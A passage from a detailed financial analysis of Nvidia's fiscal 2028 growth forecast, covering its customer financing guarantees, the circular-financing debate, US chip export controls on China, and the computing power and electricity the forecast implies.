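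Nvidia has not published the percentages, so the numbers in this example are invented. A neocloud spends $1.5 billion on a data center, including $1 billion on Nvidia equipment. The data center earns $500 million a year when fully rented. Nvidia guarantees revenue of at least $250 million a year for six years and takes 20 percent of any revenue above that.

| | Good year | Bad year |
|---|---|---|
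| Rent from other customers | $500 million | $150 million |
| Nvidia pays the neocloud | – | $100 million |
| The neocloud pays Nvidia | $50 million | – |
| The neocloud's revenue after these payments | $450 million | $250 million |

The guaranteed minimum totals $1.5 billion over six years, which equals the cost of the data center. That explains why a lender might accept the guarantee, though interest and running costs would be extra.

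Nvidia makes a gross profit of about $725 million on the equipment at a 72.5 percent margin. Six bad years would cost it $600 million, leaving about $125 million of that profit. If nobody else rented any capacity, Nvidia would pay the full $1.5 billion, about twice its gross profit. It could use the capacity for its own research, but it would probably have far more than it needed.

Kress told the analysts that "we get paid twice", once for the hardware and again from the rent, and that "we're not making loans". Both statements are accurate in a good year, but in a bad year Nvidia takes a loss that would otherwise fall on the lender, so the promise carries much of the risk of a loan. Neoclouds can also stop supplying Nvidia whenever another customer offers a better price, so Nvidia tends to end up with capacity when other customers don't want it.

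The commitments typically last six years, and at most $6 billion falls due in fiscal 2028. Nvidia has separately signed $20 billion of data center leases, with terms of about 15 years. It expects to pass these leases on to other companies but remains the tenant until it does. The leases start in fiscal 2028 and 2029, and $17 billion of the rent is due in fiscal 2032 or later.

Nvidia's cloud and lease commitments were $102 billion in November. The closest figure in the July report is $110 billion, which includes $54 billion of computing and buildings for Nvidia's own use. The two totals may not cover exactly the same contracts, but there is no sign of rapid growth. Shilov put all of Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion in November. Supply accounted for $390 billion, leaving $150 billion for everything else, compared with $143 billion in July.

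### Money from outside investors

The largest sum would come from outside investors. In August Nvidia signed preliminary agreements with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to set up platforms that would raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure over time. These firms manage money for pension funds, insurers and other large investors. They would assess each project themselves and provide the money, which the labs or neoclouds would owe them.

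If the platforms' $500 billion paid for whole data centers, it would build about 8 gigawatts at Huang's figure of $60 billion per gigawatt and bring Nvidia about $333 billion in sales. That would matter far more to Nvidia's revenue than its own investments in the labs. But Nvidia warned that the preliminary agreements might not lead to final ones, and it gave no timetable. The platforms would have to start lending by about the middle of 2027 to make much difference to fiscal 2028.

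Nvidia may also offer "limited residual-value support" for some projects. This means promising investors that the equipment will still be worth a certain amount when a lease ends, and paying the difference if it sells for less. For example, if Nvidia promised that $10 billion of chips would be worth $2 billion after four years, and they then sold for $500 million, it would pay $1.5 billion.

### Why cash flow fell short of profit

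Nvidia normally expects payment shortly after delivery. For some large purchases by investment-grade customers, meaning companies that rating agencies consider fairly safe borrowers, it allows 90 days to a year. The effect was visible in the July quarter, when NVIDIA reported net income of $59.7 billion but only $24.1 billion of cash from its operations:

| July quarter 2026 | Billions of dollars |
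|---|---|
| Net income | 59.7 |
| Gains on shares, mostly unrealized | −7.8 |
| Increase in receivables (unpaid customer bills) | −22.3 |
| Increase in inventory | −5.8 |
| Increase in prepaid expenses and other assets | −5.5 |
| Other items | +5.8 |
| Cash from operations | 24.1 |

Receivables rose from about $40.7 billion to $63.1 billion, partly because sales grew. If customers had still taken an average of 45 days to pay, as in April, receivables would have reached $47.6 billion. The other $15.5 billion came from the rise in the average to 60 days.

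The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz saw this as a sign that customers outside the hyperscalers needed credit from Nvidia. He wrote in *NVIDIA's $108b Quarter* (Tunguz, 2026) that the average had stayed between 43 and 46 days for eight quarters, and that receivables had grown 64 percent while revenue grew 18 percent. Both comparisons overstate the change. Receivables grew 64 percent since January, but 55 percent over the quarter. Nvidia's January balance sheet implies an average of 51 days, which suggests that April's 45 was unusually low, although 60 is still high.

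Tunguz's explanation also conflicts with Kress's statement that the longer terms went to investment-grade customers, since OpenAI and most neoclouds don't have that status. Nvidia does not name the buyers, but if Kress is right, the receivables mostly result from large, solvent companies using their bargaining power. Five direct customers owed 70 percent of the total, though some of these may be manufacturers that assemble systems for the final buyer.

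The timing of tax payments also made the July quarter look worse, because Nvidia made two federal income tax payments in that quarter and none in the April quarter. Over the two quarters, cash from operations was $74.4 billion, or 75 percent of net income excluding gains on shares, compared with 45 percent in the July quarter alone.

The July shortfall is therefore poor evidence that Nvidia is paying for its own sales. Its help for the labs mostly appears elsewhere in the accounts. Share purchases count as investing, so they do not reduce cash from operations, and guarantees use no cash until a customer defaults. The notes on commitments are a better guide to Nvidia's financing of customers than receivables are. Tunguz's proposed test is still useful because, if payment times kept rising after July, a one-time change for a few large buyers would no longer be enough to explain the increase.

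### The circular-financing objection

Critics argue that Nvidia gives a customer money or credit, the customer uses it to buy or rent Nvidia equipment, and Nvidia reports the sale as ordinary revenue. In their view, the higher revenue then encourages investors to value both companies more highly, which makes it easier to raise money for the next purchase. If this is right, Nvidia's sales are weaker evidence of demand than they appear. If the customer failed, Nvidia would also lose future sales at the same time as it lost its investment or had to pay on its guarantee.

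It is unclear how much Nvidia's customers would buy if they had to raise the money without its help. This is not an accusation of fraud, because the chips exist and customers use them.

Two investors known for betting against overpriced companies made the argument in November 2025. Michael Burry, who predicted the American housing crash, wrote that true end demand was tiny and that suppliers were funding almost all customers. Jim Chanos, who bet against Enron before its collapse, objected that Nvidia was investing in loss-making companies so that they could order its chips. Constantin reported that critics also called the July plan for Ohio circular.

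Burry's version was too strong, because hyperscalers provide about half of Nvidia's data center revenue and have large profits. Chanos's narrower objection has held up better. In a memo to analysts that month, Nvidia replied that, unlike the telecom supplier Lucent, it did not rely on financing its customers to increase revenue. Nine months later, Kress said that the labs could not independently secure the infrastructure they needed and that "NVIDIA is needed to help power this flywheel".

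She also addressed the objection: "we know some will call this circular financing. We see it differently." She argued in part that the labs are exceptional companies whose shares will bring excellent returns. Fortune (2026) reported that the scale of Nvidia's involvement had nevertheless weighed on its share price.

### The Lucent precedent

In the late 1990s new telephone and internet companies were building networks across the United States. Many had little revenue, so equipment makers such as Lucent, Nortel and Cisco lent them money to buy equipment. By 2000 Lucent had committed about $8 billion to customer financing, roughly a quarter of its annual revenue.

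Lucent agreed in 1998 to finance up to $2 billion of purchases by Winstar, which supplied wireless internet connections to office buildings. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001, after Lucent refused to lend it more money. A bankruptcy court later found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment long before Winstar needed it, so that Lucent could meet its own revenue targets. Many similar companies failed around the same time. Lucent's revenue fell from $21.3 billion in fiscal 2001 to $12.3 billion in fiscal 2002, and it wrote off billions of dollars in customer loans.

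Nvidia's exposure is larger relative to revenue than Lucent's was. Its $190 billion of promises to support customers equals 63 percent of its revenue over the twelve months to July. But Nvidia is much more profitable. At its early fiscal 2027 rate, its operating income would cover all $190 billion in about ten months, while Lucent's commitments were several times its annual profit in 2000. Lucent also lent the money itself, whereas many of Nvidia's promises will cost nothing if its customers succeed.

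After the telecom crash, most of the newly laid optical fiber carried no traffic, whereas cloud companies are using nearly all their Nvidia chips. But unused fiber stays usable for decades, and internet companies later bought it cheaply and used it. An AI chip that sits idle for five years may be worth little.

The Lucent comparison is therefore a better guide to what a downturn would do to Nvidia's revenue than to whether the company would survive, which it very probably would. Lucent's loan losses hurt it, but it was hurt more when customers, including many it had never financed, stopped ordering.

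### Could Nvidia redeploy the chips?

Kress said that "our risk is limited" mainly because the equipment is "fungible and durable and can be redeployed to support other customers", meaning that if one lab fails, another company can use its chips.

This defense works for chips that a neocloud or an outside investor owns, but it is weaker for the Ohio guarantee, which covers rent and power. Nvidia could move the chips out of a half-empty building, but the rent would still be due. Another tenant for the site would limit Nvidia's loss.

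The evidence from recent years mostly supports Kress. In November 2025 CoreWeave said that its A100 chips, a model from 2020, were still fully booked, and that when a contract for a large batch of H100s ended, it rented them out again at a price within 5 percent of the original. Google and Microsoft spread the cost of their servers over six years, and Meta over five and a half. But Amazon shortened its period for some servers from six years to five in 2025 because of the pace of AI development, and Burry argued that AI chips last only two or three years.

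Rental prices have been much less stable than CoreWeave's experience suggests. At the height of the 2023 shortage, an H100 rented for as much as $8 an hour. By 2025, newer chips and a larger supply had brought the price down to $2 to $3 at many providers, even though demand for AI was growing quickly.

The chips' useful life affects how much investors can recover if a borrower defaults. Suppose investors lend $8 billion against $10 billion of chips, to be repaid evenly over five years, and the borrower stops paying after two years with $4.8 billion outstanding. If the chips lose value evenly over six years, they are still worth $6.7 billion and the investors can recover everything they are owed. If the chips last only three years, they are worth $3.3 billion, leaving a $1.5 billion loss. Nvidia would bear some of that loss if it had promised to support the chips' value.

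Nvidia's new products reduce the value of its older ones. Even if Vera Rubin cuts the cost per token by much less than Kress's factor of 35, customers with a choice will prefer it to older equipment, especially where electricity is scarce. Huang joked in March 2025 that once Blackwell was shipping in volume, "you couldn't give Hoppers away", referring to the generation that includes the H100. He was wrong about the next year or so, because computing capacity was so scarce that customers kept using both generations.

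All the good evidence on resale and rental values comes from a period of shortage. The closest example of a glut is the 2022 collapse in cryptocurrency mining, when miners sold their gaming GPUs and second-hand prices of popular models fell by about half or more. That market was smaller and had different buyers, but the collapse shows how quickly prices can fall when many owners sell at once.

So whether Kress's argument holds depends on why a lab fails. Redeployment would protect Nvidia well if OpenAI lost its customers to Anthropic, because Anthropic would then need more computing power and would probably be glad to take over OpenAI's chips. It would offer little protection if customers generally lost interest in paying for AI, because every lab would have spare equipment, and neoclouds would call on Nvidia's revenue guarantees just as its new orders dried up.

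A general downturn could also hurt the customers Kress treated as safe. In late November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one place more likely to spread. If bond investors lose confidence in AI, the cloud companies that depend more on bonds will find it harder to keep buying from Nvidia.

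### How much of the forecast depends on this help

Kress estimated the labs' share at 15 percent of data center revenue in 2026 and a quarter of Nvidia's total business in fiscal 2028. The estimates are compatible because they cover different years. A quarter of all revenue in fiscal 2028 would be about 26 percent of data center revenue, so the labs' share would rise from 15 percent to about 26 percent in little more than a year.

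The one-quarter share is an upper limit on the sales that need Nvidia's help, because it seems to include everything the supported labs buy, even equipment they could finance alone. Kress said the second lab had already secured substantial computing without Nvidia's credit support. OpenAI's existing and planned commitments come to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia equipment through 2030, and the Ohio guarantee covers about a third of that.

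Nvidia's revenue also depends indirectly on OpenAI. In its quarterly report, Nvidia estimated that "one AI research and deployment company", a description OpenAI uses for itself, contributed a meaningful amount of revenue by renting from Nvidia's cloud customers.

The importance of the supported labs can be estimated by reducing their purchases and seeing what happens to the 70 percent:

| Purchases by supported labs in fiscal 2028 | Response of other customers | Nvidia's revenue growth |
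|---|---|---|
| A quarter of revenue, as Kress expects | Buy as planned | 70 percent |
| Same dollar amount as in fiscal 2027 | Buy as planned | 41 percent |
| None | Buy as planned | 28 percent |
| None | Buy everything they want | 50 percent |

The last row allows for the shortage. If customers want twice as much as Nvidia sold in fiscal 2027, and the labs account for a quarter of that demand, other customers want 1.5 times what Nvidia sold that year. They could then take much of the equipment the labs gave up, and Nvidia would still grow by 50 percent, more than analysts expected before the August call.

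A complete stop is unlikely, since the labs have revenue and can raise money elsewhere. If Nvidia withdrew its support but demand for AI stayed strong, growth would probably be between 50 and 70 percent. But if the labs cut back because their own customers were spending less, hyperscalers and neoclouds would lose some of their largest tenants and have less reason to buy Nvidia's chips. Growth could then fall to 41 percent or lower.

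## China and US export controls

Nvidia's forecast assumes that the company will sell no data center processors in China, once one of its largest markets. On the August call, Kress said that "there is no China data center compute revenue in our forward outlook" and gave geopolitical uncertainty as the reason, according to FactSet's transcript. Nvidia made the same assumption in its November guidance for the January quarter, according to secwatch.observer.

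In the July quarter, Nvidia still sold some H200 chips, from its older Hopper generation, to Chinese customers under US licenses. These sales made up less than 1 percent of data center revenue, or under $890 million. In fiscal 2025, China and Hong Kong brought in about $17 billion, or 13 percent of Nvidia's total revenue.

The forecast excludes only data center processors sold in China, so it can still include gaming cards, car computers and networking equipment sold there. It can also include chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

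### How Nvidia lost the market

The first broad US controls date from 7 October 2022, according to *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports. The bureau's 2022 rule restricted chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections, left the processors largely unchanged, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800.

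A year later, BIS closed that gap by limiting processing power itself. Its measure, total processing performance (TPP), multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each value it processes. The H100 scores about 15,800. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China with a score of 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold for one of the license requirements. The H20's fast memory still made it good at running trained AI models.

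In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license for the H20 too. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter but couldn't ship another $2.5 billion, and it took the $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. It expected to lose a further $8 billion of sales in the next quarter. This experience probably explains why Nvidia prefers to forecast no sales from China.

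Washington agreed to license the H20 in the summer of 2025, but by then Beijing was discouraging purchases. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July over alleged security flaws in the chip, and Nvidia denied having built any in. In September, the Financial Times reported that regulators had told large technology companies to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. According to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November 2025 call, large H20 orders never arrived, and H20 sales for the quarter were only about $50 million. Huang estimated that China could be worth about $50 billion a year to Nvidia if the company could sell more competitive products there.

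In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the policy for some chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The H200 qualifies, but Blackwell and Rubin are too powerful. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed half of those to US customers, the buyer must screen remote users, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States (Federal Register, 2026). That month, President Trump also imposed a 25 percent tariff on such chips when they enter the United States on their way to China. Kress said that the Hopper shipments lowered Nvidia's gross margin, and the tariff is probably part of the reason.

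### Chinese companies that rent abroad

A Chinese company that can't import Blackwell chips can rent them in another country. Before November 2026, US controls mostly governed where the chips went and who owned them, and generally did not restrict such rentals. In November 2025, for example, the Wall Street Journal reported that an Indonesian telecom company had bought 32 racks containing about 2,300 Blackwell chips for roughly $100 million, and that a Shanghai start-up would use them.

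Nvidia makes this kind of sale to the data center's owner or to the company that assembles the servers, so the revenue does not count as Chinese. Its sales by country do not reliably show where the chips are, let alone who rents them. In fiscal 2025, customers billed through Singapore accounted for 18 percent of revenue, but shipments there accounted for less than 2 percent.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

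BIS released a rule in mid-November to stop Chinese companies from getting around the controls by renting remote access to GPUs. The rule took effect on 19 November. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes two main changes.

One rule requires anyone who exports, resells or transfers advanced AI chips, anywhere in the world, to get a license if they know that the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The rule depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, although the summary introducing Johnson (2026), *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, places the affected data centers in countries under a US arms embargo. A Chinese company therefore can't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in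 Singapore.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, equal to about 760 H100s, counted across any data centers that work together as one. A single Vera Rubin NVL72 rack has 10 million to 14 million TPP, depending on which of Nvidia's published speeds is used. Such a rack brings Nvidia about $8 million, at the rough price per GPU implied by Kress's figures for Ohio. The rule therefore covers almost any serious AI project that uses the newest equipment.

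The other change is a license requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, regardless of who rents them. Buyers with a US parent company are exempt if the exporter reports the sale, so Microsoft or Amazon can still equip a data center in Malaysia without a license, but local companies can't. In August, Kress had named one of those local companies, YTL AI Cloud in Malaysia, as an example of the neoclouds spreading around the world.

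The rule also affects data centers that already have their chips. Those that were providing significant computing power to Chinese companies before 19 November have 90 days to get a license or "face future export restrictions". The deadline is 17 February 2027, in the third week of Nvidia's fiscal 2028. A data center that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips therefore has a strong reason to drop its Chinese customers or apply for a license.

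BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027, so some of this could still change. The law firm Morrison Foerster expects the threshold to be one of the main points of dispute, and it calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals contestable. An exception for commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people in shopping and video apps, may exempt part of what Chinese internet companies rent.

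### How much revenue is exposed

Outside estimates of the revenue at risk are unreliable because Nvidia reports sales by buyer, while the rule depends on who later rents the equipment. BIS did not say how much computing the rule would affect, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026).

It is possible to work out how large the exposure would have to be to matter. The table starts from the $742 billion of fiscal 2028 revenue implied by the November forecast and supposes that Nvidia loses all sales to the affected data centers for the whole year:

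| Share of fiscal 2028 revenue affected | Revenue | Growth if Nvidia resells none of the chips | Growth if it resells half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | $15 billion | 72 percent | 73 percent |
| 5 percent | $37 billion | 66 percent | 71 percent |
| 10 percent | $74 billion | 58 percent | 66 percent |

Losing about $21 billion in revenue, or 3 percent, would lower growth to the 70 percent forecast in August, while losing about $131 billion would lower it to the 44 percent that analysts once expected.

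The 10 percent case looks unlikely, since $74 billion is about 50 percent more than Huang's estimate of the whole Chinese market. But that estimate is a year old, and AI spending has grown a lot since. The license requirement for the five countries also affects local customers with no connection to China. An exposure of a few percent seems most plausible, but this is a guess.

### The Megaspeed investigation

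Megaspeed is a data center company based in Singapore's Marina Bay district. US authorities suspect it of helping to move Nvidia's most powerful chips to China. That would be more serious than renting computing power to Chinese customers, because sending such chips to China without a license has been illegal since 2022.

The Commerce and Justice departments confirmed the Megaspeed investigation in a joint statement on 16 November, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). By their account, Commerce began looking into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of direct and indirect sales to the company. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list, and federal agents inspected the company in Singapore. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The departments promised to act on "any criminal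 conduct that may have occurred", but the article mentions no charges.

Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia's chips after Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia's equipment usually passes through server makers and resellers, so Megaspeed could have obtained the chips without Nvidia breaking its own ban. The imports show that Nvidia can stop selling to a company without preventing that company from getting its chips. The controls also failed to stop blacklisted Chinese universities from obtaining Nvidia chips, according to *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026).

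The sums are tiny for Nvidia, which took in more than $787 million a day in the July quarter, so the case matters more for its effect on policy. EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of ignoring reports about Megaspeed, and that Senator Maria Cantwell also challenged the department's handling of the case. Commerce seems to have lost some of its control over the subject. Its announcement of the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

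Nvidia responded by setting up a board committee on national security and export controls, which it announced on 17 November, according to Eastmoney's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), a Chinese report on that day's earnings call.

### Stricter controls in Congress

As of 3 December, Congress was considering stricter chip controls in its annual defense bill. The Washington Sun's headline that day, *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*, suggests that the controls' prospects depended heavily on the president.

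Earlier proposals would have affected Nvidia in different ways. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer scarce chips to US buyers before selling them to China and certain other countries. The Senate included it in its version of the 2025 defense bill, but the final law left it out. It would have changed who gets Nvidia's chips but, while supply is short, probably not how many Nvidia sells. The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify chips' location, which could reveal smuggling and how much of Nvidia's current demand comes from buyers who aren't allowed to have the chips. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would extend export law to remote access itself. The November rule regulates remote access less directly, by controlling the chips that go into the data center.

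### Whether Nvidia could sell the chips to others

On 1 December, less than two weeks after the rule took effect, Kress told a UBS conference that Nvidia still expected growth of about 75 percent. EconoTimes reported that she said demand exceeded supply despite the new controls, and that "everything is completely still intact". She was also reassuring investors about Huang's brief absence, so the quoted remark may not have been mainly about exports. She gave no figure for sales that needed new licenses.

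The timing of the forecast supports her. Nvidia raised it on 17 November, when the text of the rule was already public. But the company could hardly have contacted every affected customer by then, and in Eastmoney's abridged translation of the call, Kress attributed the new figure to data center readiness, demand and customers' financing and did not mention export controls. Nvidia also gave a range of plus or minus 3 percent for January-quarter revenue, wider than the 2 percent it had used for the October quarter. The rule and the change of chief executive are both possible reasons for the wider range.

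The shortage is the best argument for Kress's view. If customers want twice as much as Nvidia sells in fiscal 2027 and it can supply only 75 percent more, about $106 billion of demand would go unmet. That is more than the largest loss in the table, so other customers could in principle buy all the chips Nvidia was unable to sell to the affected data centers. Rental prices suggest such customers exist. Kress said in November that some customers were renewing multi-year contracts for Hopper chips at up to twice the original price, and that B300 rental prices had risen more than 60 percent since the chip's launch.

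Reselling the chips may take time, however, because Nvidia gives priority to customers who have the money and a finished site. A company in Texas with no electricity can't use racks meant for a building in Malaysia. Data centers that drop their Chinese customers will also have spare capacity to rent out, which slightly reduces the need for new chips elsewhere. And if customers have exaggerated their forecasts, the $106 billion of unmet demand is overstated. The rule will therefore most likely delay some sales in the first half of fiscal 2028. It would cause a lasting loss only if the shortage ended or the rules became much tighter for countries that buy more.

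New licenses for China could raise Nvidia's growth. Sales of $10 billion there would add about 2.4 percentage points in fiscal 2028 if they didn't replace sales elsewhere. Some probably would, because the H200 uses scarce high-bandwidth memory that Nvidia's other chips also need. At the July quarter's pace, licensed sales would come to less than $4 billion a year. The limit on sales to China, half the US volume, could also tighten as American customers stop buying Hopper chips, unless BIS counts past shipments. Beijing would also have to let Chinese companies buy the chips.

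## How much computing capacity and electricity the forecast implies

Data center companies measure their sites in gigawatts because the power supply limits how many chips a site can run. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. On the August call, Kress put Nvidia's "revenue opportunity" per gigawatt at roughly $18 billion for the Hopper generation, $25 billion for Blackwell and $40 billion for Vera Rubin, according to FactSet's transcript. Huang guessed that a gigawatt of ordinary computing had once been worth $3 billion to $5 billion. The figure has risen partly because the chips are more valuable and partly because Nvidia now sells more of the equipment around them.

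### From dollars to gigawatts

Data centers brought in about 93 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the October quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). The same share of $700 billion, a round figure between the August and November forecasts, is $651 billion. At $40 billion per gigawatt, that would equip 16.3 gigawatts.

This assumes that Nvidia sells only Vera Rubin. Blackwell brings in less per gigawatt, so the same revenue from Blackwell equips more gigawatts. If R is data center revenue in billions of dollars and b is Blackwell's share of it, the total is:

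R × (b ÷ 25 + (1 − b) ÷ 40)

| Blackwell's share of data center revenue | Gigawatts at $700 billion total revenue | Gigawatts at $742 billion (November forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3 | 17.3 |
| 10 percent | 17.3 | 18.3 |
| 25 percent | 18.7 | 19.8 |
| 50 percent | 21.2 | 22.4 |
| All | 26.0 | 27.6 |

Vera Rubin already made up 19 percent of data center revenue in the October quarter, when production shipments began, and Kress expected supply to keep growing. A Blackwell share of 10 to 25 percent for all of fiscal 2028 seems reasonable, and with that share the November forecast implies 18 to 20 gigawatts.

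The $40 billion is less certain than the mix. It is an "opportunity", meaning what Nvidia earns if the customer buys everything it offers, and Amazon, for example, designs much of its own networking. If customers spend $30 billion per gigawatt on average, $651 billion equips 22 gigawatts. If instead Kress's figure leaves out a 15 percent price increase, the true figure is $46 billion and the total falls to 14 gigawatts. Vera Rubin Ultra, which Kerravala reports is due in 2027, should also bring in more per gigawatt. Aaron Rakers of Wells Fargo suggested $60 billion or $80 billion for later generations, but Huang said only that the number would be higher.

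Foxconn, which assembles the racks, estimates that a gigawatt site would hold up to 3,557 of them at roughly $9.1 million each, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. The racks would then cost up to about $32 billion, which is compatible with Kress's $40 billion if the rest pays for networking and other equipment outside them. Foxconn's $47 billion for the whole site is well below Huang's $60 billion, and the two figures probably don't cover the same buildings and power equipment.

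Kress and Foxconn may not mean the same thing by a gigawatt. Kress's figures for the Ohio campus work out to 353,000 GPUs per gigawatt, while Foxconn's racks would hold 256,000 per gigawatt. Kress may have counted only the power that reaches the computers, while Foxconn may have counted the power for the whole site, including cooling.

### Why computing power grows faster than revenue

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, compares chips by converting them into "H100-equivalents". It divides a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of the H100, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023. A Vera Rubin rack equals about 640 H100s, based on Nvidia's published speeds. A gigawatt of Vera Rubin equals 2.3 million H100s based on Foxconn's number of racks per gigawatt, or 3.1 million based on Kress's number of GPUs. A gigawatt of Blackwell equals roughly 1.2 million.

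The table below applies these figures to the November forecast. It is based on the assumptions that Vera Rubin brings in $40 billion in the January quarter, after the $20 billion that Shilov reported for the October quarter, and that Blackwell provides 25 percent of data center revenue in fiscal 2028.

| Nvidia's data center sales | Fiscal 2027 | Fiscal 2028 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $394 billion | $690 billion | up 75 percent |
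| Power capacity equipped | 15 gigawatts | 20 gigawatts | up about a third |
| Computing power, in H100-equivalents | 20 million | 38 million to 49 million | roughly doubles |

Revenue therefore grows more than twice as fast as the electrical power needed, but more slowly than computing capacity. A gigawatt of Vera Rubin costs 60 percent more than a gigawatt of Blackwell and does about 1.9 to 2.6 times as much arithmetic, so the price of a given amount of computing falls by 15 to 40 percent.

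This makes Nvidia less vulnerable to a shortage of electricity than its growth rate suggests. Suppose the world's data centers could take only 15 gigawatts of Nvidia's equipment in fiscal 2028, the same as the year before. If all of it were Vera Rubin, Nvidia's total revenue would still grow by about 48 percent. If a quarter of data center revenue came from Blackwell, total revenue would grow by 29 percent.

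### Nvidia's claim of 30 times the throughput

Kress told the analysts that Vera Rubin produces 30 times as many tokens per second per megawatt as Grace Blackwell Ultra, the best version of the previous generation. The outside research firm SemiAnalysis measured a much smaller gain when it ran DeepSeek R1, an open Chinese model, on early engineering samples. They delivered 5.4 times the performance per megawatt and 5 times the performance per dollar of the GB200, the first version of Blackwell. SemiAnalysis expects Vera Rubin's lead to grow as programmers improve the software for the new chips.

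Nvidia earlier claimed up to 10 times Blackwell's throughput per megawatt when running the model Kimi K2, and up to 35 times for very large models when customers add Groq-based processors.

The ratio depends heavily on how quickly each user needs an answer. A system that can reply slowly serves many users at once and produces many tokens per megawatt. When every user wants a fast reply, it can serve fewer at once, and an older system may manage very few. Comparing the two systems at that speed can give a very large ratio even if the new one is only a few times better at ordinary work. The 30-times figure may therefore be true for some demanding tasks, but it is a poor estimate for the average data center.

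The chip itself has changed less. Rubin has 336 billion transistors, 60 percent more than its predecessor, according to SemiAnalysis. Much of the remaining gain comes from faster memory and connections, and from arithmetic with less precise numbers. These improvements explain why useful output can grow faster than a count of H100-equivalents. Li estimated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

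With the measured gain of 5.4 times, the equipment Nvidia sells in fiscal 2028 could produce about 3.6 times as many tokens as the equipment it sells in fiscal 2027. With Nvidia's figure of 30 times, it could produce almost 7 times as many. Even that might not satisfy customers, since *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

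### Compared with the world's AI computing

Nobody has an exact count of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates the total from financial reports, company statements and analysts' research, as described in its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that the estimate was more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026.

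Estimates for mid-2026 are further apart. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, cites an Epoch count of more than 60 large sites with the equivalent of 12 million H100s, or about 27 percent of all deployed AI computing, which implies a total of 44 million. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, found that the total had grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, 15 million in January would become only 27 million in July. The 44 million figure may be too high because the count includes sites still under construction.

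On either estimate, Nvidia's fiscal 2028 sales would add about as much computing power as the world had in mid-2026, and possibly much more. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Nvidia's sales would add at least 22 times that amount.

Nvidia's forecast implies that the computing power it ships will grow a little more slowly than the recent industry trend. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*. If its shipments followed the industry trend, they would total about 22 million in 2026, close to the 20 million estimated above from revenue, and 54 million in 2027. The forecast implies 38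 million to 49 million in 2027.

Nvidia's rivals may not slow down. At the end of 2025, Nvidia accounted for 65.5 percent of the computing power that Voronoi counted and Google for 22 percent, with AMD, Amazon and Huawei far behind. Epoch AI estimated that Broadcom, which helps Google make its TPUs, doubled its TPU shipments from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, reaching 2 million H100-equivalents. If the whole market grew at Epoch's usual rate, those shipments were still about 22 percent of the market. Google has therefore kept pace with a very fast-growing market, but one strong quarter doesn't show that it is overtaking Nvidia.

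### Where the power would come from

If Nvidia keeps about two-thirds of the market and its rivals' chips use similar amounts of power, its 18 to 20 gigawatts of equipment would be part of about 28 to 30 gigawatts of new AI equipment worldwide. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* compared all existing AI power capacity to New York State's peak demand, around 30 gigawatts. The industry would thus have to find room in one year for about as much equipment as it had installed by the end of 2025.

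A fairer comparison is with 2026, for which the same method gives about 23 gigawatts. The capacity that developers connect each year has to rise by a fifth to a third, which is a large increase for builders and power companies but far less than 75 percent.

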